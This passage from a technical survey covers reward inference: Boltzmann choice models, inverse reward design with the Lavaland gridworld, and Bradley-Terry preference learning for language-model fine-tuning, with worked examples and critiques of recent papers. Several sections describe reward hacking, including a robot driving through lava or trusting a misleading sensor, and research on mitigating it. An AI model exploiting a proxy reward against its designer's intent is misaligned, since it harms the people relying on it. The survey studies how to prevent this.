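The Boltzmann choice rule can be justified as an approximation even if people do not follow it exactly. It needs only a reward for each option and a single parameter, β, and it applies equally to demonstrations, comparisons and an off switch. It gives every option a nonzero probability, so one surprising choice cannot rule out the true reward function. When the reward is a weighted sum of features of the options, the log-likelihood is concave in the weights, so a search for the best weights cannot get stuck at an inferior local maximum. For a single kind of feedback, an error in β changes only the scale of the fitted reward, and many errors in the shape of the rule do not change which option is best.

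The rule also has a practical record. Cundy and Filan cite its use in studies of how people bet, where they look in advertisements and how the brain makes decisions. (They also say that it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. In Luce's sense it satisfies that condition, and Debreu's objection was that people do not.)

This defence is strongest where the options are distinct, mistakes are mostly random and the learner needs to know only which option is best. It is weaker when the learner needs the size of a reward difference, because an error in the choice model directly affects that estimate. The defence also gives little support to a confident posterior, because as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the reward functions that fit best under the assumed rule, whether or not the rule is right.

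*Supervised Reward Inference* proposes training a model to map behaviour directly to rewards, without an explicit choice rule. The training examples come from tasks where the rewards are known or someone can label them. The model can learn biases that nobody has written into an equation, but it depends on the labels being right and on people behaving similarly when no labels are available.

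## Inverse reward design: inferring the true reward from a proxy

Writing a reward function is also a choice, so a learner can treat the written function as evidence of what its author wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) apply this idea to an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function, tests it on maps of grass and dirt, and is satisfied. Her function has no penalty for lava, so when the robot later comes across some, it drives through it.

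The reward function Alice wrote is the proxy, and the one she wanted the robot to follow is the true reward function. The robot has to infer the true reward function from the proxy and the training environment before it acts in a new one.

### Two exponentials

As in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the reward of a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of its features, here written w·φ(ξ). Let w̃ be the weights in the proxy and w* the true ones. The first exponential describes how Alice expects the robot to behave in training:

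π(ξ | w̃) ∝ exp(w̃·φ(ξ))

This is the maximum-entropy trajectory distribution of Ziebart and colleagues, except that Alice sets the weights herself instead of fitting them to measured averages. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use the formula without the constraint from which it was derived.

The second exponential describes Alice's choice of proxy:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average of φ(ξ) over the trajectories that the proxy produces in training, so w*·φ̃ is the expected true reward. A perfect designer would choose the proxy that maximizes this reward, and β measures how close Alice comes. The paper assumes this exponential as a model of near-optimal design. An observer could derive it from the shortfall argument of Jeon and colleagues, but only if the observer knows how far designers fall short on average.

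Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over true weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w), with Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ̃(v)) dv

The integral runs over every proxy v Alice could have written, and φ̃(v) is the average of the features under v. Each true reward function scores those proxies differently, so each has its own normaliser.

### A map with no lava

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, a short one across 2 squares of grass and a longer one across 4 squares of dirt. Alice can write one of two proxies. "Spare" gives −3 per grass square and −1 per dirt square, so the grass route scores −6 and the dirt route −4. "Hurry" gives −1 per square of either, so the scores are −2 and −4. The modelled robot takes the dirt route with probability 0.88 under "spare" and 0.12 under "hurry". The true reward function is one of these two, with equal prior probabilities, and β = 1.

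| True reward | Expected true reward if she writes "spare" | If she writes "hurry" | Normaliser | Probability that she writes "spare" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spare" | −4.24 | −5.76 | 0.018 | 0.82 |
| "Hurry" | −3.76 | −2.24 | 0.130 | 0.18 |

If Alice writes "spare", the posterior probability that she means it is 0.82. Without the normalisers it would be 0.38, because "hurry" has milder penalties and gives a higher expected reward whichever proxy she writes. Omitting the normalisers is also the error in Ramachandran and Amir's printed posterior.

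If each reward function also has a lava weight of −10, 0 or 10 per square, with equal prior probabilities, there are six possible proxies and six possible true reward functions. No training route crosses lava, so the proxy's lava weight does not change the robot's behaviour, and the true lava weight does not change the reward of that behaviour. Every normaliser triples, and the factor of three cancels. Each lava weight therefore still has a posterior probability of one third, and "spare" on grass and dirt still has a probability of 0.82.

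This holds for any lava weight Alice writes. Even if she had thought of lava and deliberately written −10, the model would ignore that weight, because it uses a proxy only as evidence about which behaviour is good in the training environment.

### Approximating the normaliser

In a realistic problem, the normaliser is an integral over all possible weights, and evaluating each proxy requires solving a planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations.

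One approximation replaces the integral with a sum over randomly sampled proxies. In the experiments in "Inverse Reward Design", it helped to add the candidate true reward function to the sample. A likely reason is that a designer whose true weights are w does well by choosing w as the proxy, so this term is usually among the largest, and a small random sample could easily miss it. (The printed formula leaves out the exponential in the added term, evidently by mistake.) The result still depends on which proxies are sampled.

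The other approximation integrates over trajectories instead of proxies:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This gives the posterior that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning would produce from β demonstrations with average features φ̃. The parameter β now acts as a number of imaginary demonstrations rather than a direct measure of Alice's skill as a designer. The approximation avoids planning for every alternative proxy, but it no longer compares Alice's proxy with the others she could have written. Since φ̃ comes from the proxy's own trajectory distribution, the likelihood is always highest at the proxy's weights, though it still doesn't vary with the weight on lava.

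The exact model can favour other weights, depending on which proxies were available. Suppose Alice's true penalty for grass might also be −10. If "spare" and "hurry" are the only proxies available, a person with this stronger aversion writes "spare" with probability close to 1, compared with 0.82 for someone whose true penalty is −3. If the person could also have written −10 in the proxy, these probabilities fall to 0.13 for the stronger aversion and 0.40 for the weaker one. "Spare" is then evidence against the stronger aversion, by about 3 to 1. The trajectory approximation puts the odds at 4.7 to 1.

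The robot therefore needs a correct list of the proxies the designer considered. *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* classifies the ways a robot's list of a person's options can be wrong. It sets aside cases where the person's choice is missing from the robot's list, because the robot could detect this and fall back on a safe policy. Alice's case is harder to detect because "spare" is on both her list and the robot's.

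### Planning for the worst case

On a new map, the short route crosses one square of dirt and one of lava, and the detour crosses four squares of dirt. The average lava weight under the posterior is 0, so the short route has an expected reward of −1 and the detour −4. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a robot behaves as if the mean reward function were certain, and so ignores the posterior's uncertainty.

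The planner samples a set of reward functions from the posterior and chooses the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across the samples. In the example, the lava route scores −11 at worst and the detour −4, so the robot takes the detour.

This planner's choice depends on where the features have their zero point. Subtracting the lava route's features from those of both routes leaves the difference between the routes unchanged under every reward function. The lava route now scores 0 under all of them, but the detour scores −13 if lava is worth 10, so the planner chooses the lava. The rewards therefore have to be measured relative to a reference point. "Inverse Reward Design" compares three: the initial state, the average features from training, and the logarithm of the trajectory normaliser for each sampled reward function. The training features worked best in a preliminary comparison.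 In the example they contain no lava, so using them as the reference makes the planner choose the detour again.

Taking the worst case separately at each step was also much more robust than taking it once for the whole trajectory. "Inverse Reward Design" suggests that this is because the number of samples was limited. Taking the worst case over the whole trajectory requires a single sampled reward function to contain the worst value for every terrain at once.

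The planner also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Its caution depends on the range of the prior. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that if the set of reward functions compatible with an expert's behaviour is unbounded, the worst case can diverge for every policy, and any policy then solves the planning problem.

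A milder rule subtracts a multiple of the posterior standard deviation from the mean. Bajgar and colleagues tried it in 2026 with a posterior learned from demonstrations. The reward estimates were fairly precise for every square except one, whose prior had a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. Under the posterior mean, the action leading through that square had a Q-value of 8.0, and going around had 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations lowered the first value to 2.7, and the learner went around.

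### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland and measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered a lava square. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps contained 5 percent lava.

In two simple versions, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain type and a randomly drawn proxy reward. The first version tested side effects, as in Alice's story. The second tested reward hacking, where a robot earns a high proxy reward in a way the designer did not intend. Two sensors agreed about the terrain in training, but on the test map, one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that relies on the wrong sensor heads for the lava. Inverse reward design leaves the robot uncertain which sensor matters, so the worst-case planner looks for a target on which both agree.

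Two harder versions had no feature for terrain. Each terrain type produced random 50-dimensional observations, and the designer wanted rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. One version used a linear reward function fitted to 1,000 observations. The other assigned the rewards to the outputs of a terrain classifier that had no category for lava.

Robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that followed the proxy literally. The results with raw observations were close to those of the simple versions. All methods did worse with the classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

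The comparison lacks a robot that uses the same worst-case planner with the prior alone, which would have shown how much the inference added. In the side-effects version, the posterior for the lava weight is just the prior, so the planner and the width of the prior account for much of the caution. The comparison also measures only contact with lava, so a robot that refused to move would have scored perfectly. No human designers took part, and "Inverse Reward Design" lists human studies and models of systematic design errors as future work.

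### Asking for several proxies

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces one large choice of proxy with a series of small ones. In its example, Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts a proxy until a shopping program picks the right flight, a nonstop one for $7. The learner can infer nothing about overnight flights from this choice, so it offers her two reward functions, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Her answer shows that she cares more about avoiding the overnight flight than about the $2 difference in price.

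When a query is a short list of reward functions, the normaliser is a sum of a few terms, and the learner knows which options the designer had. In other queries, the designer sets the weights of a few features while the rest stay fixed. The learner picks the query whose answer it expects to reveal the most about the true reward function.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each and on a navigation task on a 10 × 10 grid. They measured regret, the true reward lost compared with the best plan. After as few as five queries, even randomly chosen small queries led to lower regret than repeated use of the original method, and actively chosen ones did better still. The simulated designers followed the assumed choice rule exactly, with the same β of 0.5 that the learner used, so the experiments did not test how well people would answer. The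 method also planned with the posterior mean. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot infer the weight of a feature absent from training, so lava remains a problem.

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked designers for a separate proxy in each training environment. They assumed that the robot follows the best trajectory under each proxy, so the only exponential left in the model is the designer's. If the designer writes each proxy without regard to the others, the likelihoods multiply, and each environment provides evidence about the features it contains. They approximated the normalisers with random samples.

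Two studies tested this method with people. In one, 30 people wrote reward functions for five gridworlds, and in the other, 60 people wrote them for a robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Averaged over the two studies, designing separate reward functions took 51.4 percent less time than designing one for all environments, and planning with the posterior mean gave 69.8 percent less regret on new environments. In further gridworld studies, the advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. The two processes performed about equally when each environment contained only two types or all five. Participants were shown the desired trajectory and had to reproduce it, so the studies tested how well people can write a reward function for a known goal, but not whether they know what they want.

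### Recent work on imperfect proxies

Some recent work protects against a bad proxy without computing a posterior. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) plans for the worst reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy under a reference policy, so the designer chooses a correlation instead of a prior and a β. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under regularity conditions, that as a system optimises its proxy more strongly, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. If the true reward rises and then falls, it is best to stop optimising at the turning point.

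Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, doubt that a designer can specify a safe objective in advance at all. They study a highly capable agent that maximises a fixed reward function over outcomes, and prove a lower bound on how much information that function must contain about the true one:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is a relative entropy that compares the average true reward needed for safety with roughly what the agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary reward function. If these are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a million, a safe reward function must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about the true one. The agent may be unable to reach any given safe outcome, so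 the designer must in effect provide a long list of alternatives, which is why the factor 1/p is large.

Treating the proxy as evidence is not enough for inverse reward design to avoid this bound. The posterior contains no information about the true reward function beyond the prior and what the designer wrote, and its mean is again a fixed reward function. But the theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, or at least that outcomes fall into groups with independent rewards. Lavaland violates this assumption because one weight for grass determines the value of grass on every map. The argument applies better where no short list of features describes what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not expect their method to work there either, unless the prior included a good approximation to the true reward function.

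Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting the agent's capabilities or letting it keep learning about the designer's preferences while it acts. If the robot kept learning, Alice could tell it about lava once it had found some.

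## Preference comparisons and language models

Mindermann and colleagues reduced a designer's work to choosing from a short list of reward functions. Developers of language models ask a person only which of two answers to the same prompt is better. From many such choices they fit a reward model, a neural network that scores any answer to any prompt, and then fine-tune the language model towards answers with high scores. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, involves two exponentials. One describes which answer a person picks, and the other describes how often the fine-tuned model gives each answer. The first supplies the likelihood for a distribution over reward functions, but neither is itself such a distribution.

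### From comparisons to a posterior

The usual model of the person is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann choice rule for two options. With β = 1, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B for prompt x is

σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, describes the standard training procedure. For each comparison, let m be the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. Training minimises the average of −ln σ(m), the logistic loss. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Minimising this average is maximum-likelihood estimation, and it produces a single reward function.

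To get a posterior, one adds a prior p(θ) over the parameters θ of the reward model:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) × σ(m₁) × σ(m₂) × … × σ(mₙ)

Taking minus the logarithm gives the energy:

E(θ) = Σ ln(1 + exp(−mᵢ)) − ln p(θ)

The energy is therefore the summed logistic loss plus a term from the prior. As in the first section, the Boltzmann form comes from taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule, not from maximising entropy.

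Suppose four annotators compare two routes that a travel assistant could recommend, the park and the main road, and three choose the park. Let d be the park's lead in reward, with a standard normal prior. The energy is 3 ln(1 + exp(−d)) + ln(1 + exp(d)) + d²/2. Maximum likelihood omits the last term and gives d = ln 3 = 1.10, which matches the observed odds. The posterior peaks at 0.51 and gives a probability of 0.77 that the park is better. The difference matters most when data are scarce. If there is only one annotator, who chooses the park, the logistic loss keeps falling as d grows, so maximum likelihood has no finite estimate, but the posterior peaks at 0.40.

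### What comparisons leave undetermined

Both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt, so adding a constant, such as 10, to the score of every answer to that prompt does not change the margin between them. The constant can be different for every prompt without changing the likelihood. Comparisons therefore provide no direct evidence on whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another. A reward model still produces scores that one could compare across prompts, but differences between prompts in these scores come from the prior, the network and its initialisation.

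The constants don't affect the ranking of answers to one prompt, but they can ruin an estimate of uncertainty. Suppose two reward models are trained from different starting points. One scores the park 3 and the main road 1, and the other scores them 8 and 6. Both imply that people prefer the park with probability 0.88, but each option's score has a standard deviation of 3.5 across the two models. If we put an interval of one standard deviation either side of each mean score and take the smallest and largest margins these intervals allow, the probability of preferring the park appears to range from 0.006 to 0.9999. *RewardUQ* describes a penalty that keeps the scores centred on zero as a crucial and often neglected remedy.

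Comparisons can also leave feature weights undetermined. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a comparison provides evidence only about the weights of features on which the two answers differ. If a feature never differs within a pair, its weight keeps its prior distribution, as the lava weight did in inverse reward design.

### Temperature and disagreement

Suppose annotators pick the better of two answers 90 percent of the time. The odds are 9 to 1, so the difference in reward divided by the temperature is ln 9, or about 2.20. Doubling the temperature halves this to ln 3, or about 1.10. The odds fall to 3 to 1, and the annotators pick the better answer only 75 percent of the time. In general, doubling the temperature replaces the odds by their square root.

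As with demonstrations, comparisons depend only on the reward divided by the temperature. Most reward models set the temperature to 1, so the scale of their scores reflects how consistent the comparisons are. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two projects in which pairs of annotators agreed on 68 and 72 percent of comparisons. If every comparison were equally hard and annotators made independent mistakes, 68 percent agreement would mean that each picks the better answer 80 percent of the time. Careful annotators who want different things could produce the same figure, and the Bradley-Terry model does not distinguish between the two cases.

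### The best policy under a penalty

After fitting the reward model, developers hold it fixed and change the language model. Korbak and colleagues point out that maximising reward alone would lead to a model that always gives the single answer with the highest score. This would happen even with a perfect reward function. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. For one prompt, the objective is

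J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − T Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the probability of answer y, π_ref is the reference policy and T is the weight on the penalty. The second sum is the relative entropy of π from π_ref. To find the best policy, define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/T) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = T ln(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + T ln Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel:

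J(π) = T ln Z − T Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π\*(y))

The remaining sum is the relative entropy of π from π\*. It is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum.

For the navigation app in the first section, trained on the "quiet" scores with T = 1, π\* recommends the main road, the river and the park with probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. J is 1.03 for π\*, compared with 0.70 for the reference policy and 0.39 for a policy that always recommends the park.

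### A posterior that contains no doubt about the reward

Korbak and colleagues call π\* a Bayesian posterior, with the original language model as the prior and the reward function as the source of evidence. Fine-tuning approximates this posterior. Korbak's later thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), defines the evidence as the assumption that the language model is optimal. This step uses no observations of people. The exponential turns a score into a factor that multiplies probabilities, and Korbak and colleagues describe it as the standard choice among several. To enforce a strict rule such as "never curse", one could instead delete every answer that contains a curse and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

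The probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 are how often the app recommends each route when "quiet" is taken as given. They would be the same whether the developers had inferred "quiet" from one comparison or from a million. If the developers are unsure which reward is right, they need a second distribution, over the rewards themselves. Suppose they give "quiet" a probability of 0.84 and "speed" 0.16. The objective J is linear in the reward, so its expected value for any policy depends only on the mean scores, which are 0.32, 1 and 1.68. The best policy then recommends the routes with probabilities of about 0.27, 0.32 and 0.42. Developers who were certain that the true scores were 0.32, 1 and 1.68 would train the same policy.

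*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* calls π\* a Gibbs posterior and also uses "posterior" in its ordinary sense. Its first part has a posterior over the tasks that could have produced the examples in a prompt, which changes as examples arrive.

The Bayesian reading lets Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. One can reach the same target by fine-tuning the model or by filtering samples as the model produces them. They concede that their view gives limited guidance on settings such as T. It also does not explain the observation that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the relative entropy during training.

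### Recovering a reward from a policy

The formula for π\* can be solved for the reward:

r(y) = T ln(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + T ln Z

For the trained app, the logarithms of the ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the "quiet" scores 0, 1 and 2 minus 1.03. The subtracted constant, ln Z, is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one substitutes the formula into the Bradley-Terry model, and comparisons cannot determine it.

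Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this cancellation to skip the separate reward model. The developers minimise the logistic loss with the margin

m = T ln(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − T ln(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻))

where y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. They adjust π directly, and the reward is implicit in the ratio of π to π_ref. The survey by Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, prints a version without π_ref. That version is correct only if the reference policy gives all answers equal probability, and its final loss also multiplies by β where the preceding line divides by it.

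The method is still maximum likelihood, so it yields one policy and one implicit reward function. It also has the single-annotator problem. If the data contain one comparison of two answers, the loss keeps falling as long as training can make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

Chennakesavalu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Energy Rank Alignment*, raise this objection in proposing a method for generating molecules. They assume that the reward is an explicit function, such as a computed chemical property, and write it as U = −r, which they call an energy "to make clear the connection to statistical physics". Their objective contains both an entropy bonus and a penalty for leaving the reference policy, and its optimum is

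π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(γ/(1+γ)) exp(−βU(y)/(1+γ))

Here β is a true inverse temperature and γ sets the strength of the penalty relative to the entropy bonus. As γ approaches zero, the reference policy stops affecting the optimum, which becomes a plain Boltzmann distribution, and as γ grows, the optimum approaches the reference policy. With γ = 1 and β = 2, the app would recommend its three routes with probabilities of about 0.13, 0.27 and 0.60. Two separate settings control how varied the outputs are and how close they stay to the original model, whereas the usual objective has only T. The user chooses both, and the distribution again ranges over outputs for a fixed reward, as with the molecules, where U does not have to be inferred from behaviour.

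### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer an actual posterior over reward functions for a language model. They try to recover the objective behind a model's fine-tuning from its outputs alone. For the main experiment, they trained "expert" models themselves, with a toxicity classifier as the reward and a penalty for diverging from the original model, so they knew the true objective. They then gave the expert and the original model the same prompts, taken from a collection of web text that tends to provoke toxic continuations. Each model completed each prompt with about 20 tokens (word fragments), and the expert's completion always counted as the preferred one.

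The reward of a completion is θ·φ, where φ is a list of features that a frozen language model computes from the text. The posterior has three ingredients:

- a Gaussian prior on θ, centred on zero, with the same variance for every weight;
- a Bradley-Terry likelihood, σ(αθ·Δφ) for each pair, where Δφ is the difference in features and α is a fixed inverse temperature;
- a variational approximation, which replaces the exact posterior by the closest Gaussian in which all the weights are independent.

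Bradley-Terry looks out of place here, since no person compares the completions. Bou and colleagues treat the expert as a noisy source of preferences, but the penalised optimum provides a better justification. Suppose an auditor sees completions a and b, one from each model, without knowing which is which. The odds that a came from the expert are

(π_E(a) π_B(b)) / (π_B(a) π_E(b))

where π_E is the expert and π_B the original model. If the expert is exactly π_B exp(R/T)/Z, everything cancels except exp((R(a) − R(b))/T). This is the Bradley-Terry model, and its temperature is the penalty weight from training. The exponential then comes from how the developers trained the expert and not from a theory of human choice. In practice the match is approximate, because training stops short of the optimum and the sampling method excluded unlikely tokens.

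Bou and colleagues report these results for two sizes of Llama, a family of open models from Meta. The last row is the logarithm of the determinant of the posterior covariance, where a lower value means a tighter posterior.

| Measure | Toxicity, 1 billion parameters | Toxicity, 8 billion | Helpfulness, 1 billion | Helpfulness, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
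| Single texts: chance that a good one outscores a bad one | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Pairwise Brier score | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| Log-determinant | −897 | −1285 | −778 | −1184 |

The inferred reward clearly separates toxic from non-toxic text, and it does so better with the larger model's features. Model size makes little difference for helpfulness, where a different reward model provided the ground truth.

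The pairwise calibration figures are harder to accept. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. When a model misranks a pair, it gives the true outcome a probability below one half, so the squared gap for that pair is more than 0.25. A model that misranks 24.8 percent of pairs must therefore score at least 0.062, but the reported score is 0.053. The other three columns have the same inconsistency. The accuracies and the Brier scores must come from different probabilities or different pairs, perhaps because Bou and colleagues apply a rescaling before measuring calibration.

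#### Does a tighter posterior mean a better answer?

Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each as the prior for the next. The log-determinant fell in every round, which they present as evidence that ambiguity was shrinking. They also suggest that an increase would reveal conflicting data or a wrong model.

With this likelihood, however, a fully converged approximation can never expand. Every comparison, whatever its label, adds a nonnegative amount to the precision (inverse variance) of every weight. Conflicting labels tighten the posterior more than agreeing ones, because the logistic curve is most informative near even odds. In the four-annotator example, the approximate variance of the park's lead is 0.56 if all four choose the park, 0.52 if three do and 0.50 if they split evenly. Contraction shows that data have arrived, but it would also occur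 with random labels.

Bou and colleagues also found a log-determinant of −897 with five rounds and −196 with a single round, with similar accuracy. They attribute the difference to the sequential procedure. Under exact Bayesian inference, however, the same data give the same posterior whether they are processed in one batch or five, so the difference must have another cause. The single round may have used less data, or its 3,000 optimisation steps may have been too few.

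Treating the weights as independent causes a further problem when two features always change together. The data then determine only the sum of their weights, and the variance in the direction of their difference stays at its prior value, say 1. If the comparisons add 9 to the precision of each weight, the approximation gives a variance of 0.1 in both directions, which understates the uncertainty about the difference tenfold.

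#### Diagnostics and retraining

When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the posterior variance of the reward distinguished the affected completions from clean ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The posterior mean scored 0.63 to 0.70, and the toxicity classifier did hardly better than chance. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance and a completion's distance from the training data. For a linear reward, a high correlation is almost guaranteed because the variance is itself a weighted squared distance in feature space. Since the variance measures how unusual a text is, it can be low for a familiar text whose reward is wrong.

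In the last stage, Bou and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. This is good evidence that the later estimates were usable. But the fine-tuning used only the posterior mean, so the result shows the value of more data rather than of the posterior's width. They acknowledge that linear rewards, frozen features and the use of a classifier in place of human judgement limit how far the results generalize.

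### Ensembles and Laplace approximations

Most reward models have far too many parameters for an exact posterior. *RewardUQ* compares four substitutes:

| Method | Where the range of rewards comes from |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of small networks | Different random starts on top of one frozen language model |
| Ensemble of adapters | Several sets of small trainable changes throughout the language model |
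| Dropout | One model trained by direct preference optimisation, run repeatedly with random parts switched off |
| Bayesian linear head | A Gaussian posterior over the weights of the last layer |

The last method uses a Laplace approximation, which finds the peak of the posterior and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature there. For the four annotators, this gives a standard deviation of 0.72 for the park's lead and a probability of 0.76 that the park is better, close to the exact 0.77. An ensemble's spread depends instead on the random starts and on how strongly training keeps each member near its own start. No similar formula connects that spread to a posterior, so the two are only analogous.

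All four methods were trained on three collections of comparisons and tested on a separate benchmark, using a score that rewards confident correct rankings and penalises confident wrong ones. The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on one of the three collections. The choice of starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that rely on frozen features did much better when the features came from a model already trained to predict preferences.

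Even the Bayesian head only approximated the posterior. To save computation, the authors left out the factor that measures how informative each comparison is, which is never more than 1/4. Leaving it out would shrink the standard deviation for the four annotators from 0.72 to 0.45. An adjustable multiplier then sets the width of the intervals, so they differ from those Bayes' rule would give.

Several methods use the last-layer posterior. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) adds a posterior over about 512 parameters to a finished reward model and uses it to decide which comparisons to request next. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers an answer's advantage, which is its reward minus an average reward. Under a Gaussian posterior the advantage is Gaussian too, so one can calculate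 the probability that it has the wrong sign. If the advantage has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, that probability is 0.16. Because the advantage is a difference, a constant added to all the rewards cancels. The paper's proposed method uses no probabilities and instead calculates how far the weights would have to move before the sign changed.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) avoids retraining by treating the reward as an unknown variable and inferring a posterior for it from a few examples given at the time of use.

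It is less clear whether any of this improves the final language model. The experiments in *RewardUQ* stop before fine-tuning by design. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) describe the benefits reported for language models as modest and note that people find it hard to supply a prior over reward functions. They instead ask people for a single proxy reward function and use comparisons to correct it.

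### How well Bradley-Terry fits

For one pair of answers, the Bradley-Terry model fits any preference rate between 0 and 1. It can fail only when several pairs share an answer. If people prefer A to B 73 percent of the time and B to C 73 percent of the time, the model adds the log odds and predicts that they prefer A to C 88 percent of the time.

The model also rules out true cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A few observed cycles do not refute it, because noise also produces them. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and one comparison per pair, 13 percent of such triples would form a cycle even if the model were exactly right. A suitable test, set out in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), compares the observed share of cycles with the shares expected from coin flips and from the fitted model, and checks how well the fitted scores predict pairs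 left out of the fit. That study tests language models' film choices, but the method would work equally well on human judgements.

Much published use of the model includes no such check. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) fits scores to people's comparisons of marketing ideas from different language models. The best and worst models are 0.45 apart, which implies that people would prefer the best to the worst 61 percent of the time. The scores are a useful summary, but they are no evidence that the log odds add up, because any set of comparisons yields scores. The calibration results in *RewardUQ* are more relevant. Predicted and actual preference rates differed by less than 0.1 on average for the two model sizes examined. But these models were trained on labels from AI feedback, so the result is only indirect evidence about people.

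Sun and van der Schaar write that researchers traditionally chose Bradley-Terry "on heuristic grounds". They defend the choice by arguing that many uses, such as picking the best of several answers, only require scores that rank answers correctly. This argument gives no reason to prefer the logistic form, and they report that simple classifiers trained to tell chosen from rejected answers often do better when labels are noisy. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry, under particular assumptions about the distribution of rewards, as a special case of a broader model.

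The most serious difficulty is pooling comparisons from annotators who differ in how carefully they judge. Suppose half the annotators judge carefully, with β = 4, and the other half guess at random. For two answers whose rewards differ by 1, the better one wins 74 percent of comparisons. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to that rate predicts 89 percent for a difference of 2, but the true figure is 75 percent, because the guessers still pick the better answer only half the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) handles this case by letting annotators differ in rationality while sharing one reward function.

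When people want different things, there is no shared reward function to find. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues for the case where preferences depend on something the learner does not observe. If the pairs of answers are drawn uniformly, the fitted scores rank each answer by its average probability of winning a comparison (the Borda count), not its average value to people.

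Suppose 60 percent of people value answer A above B by 3 units, and 40 percent value B above A by 10. People choose A in 57 percent of comparisons, so the model estimates A's reward to be 0.29 higher than B's, although people value B more by 2.2 units on average. More data make the problem worse because the posterior concentrates around this wrong estimate. After 4,000 comparisons and with a broad prior, the posterior standard deviation of the difference would be about 0.03, and the posterior would put nearly all its probability on A having the higher reward.

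## Maximum entropy applied to the reward parameters themselves

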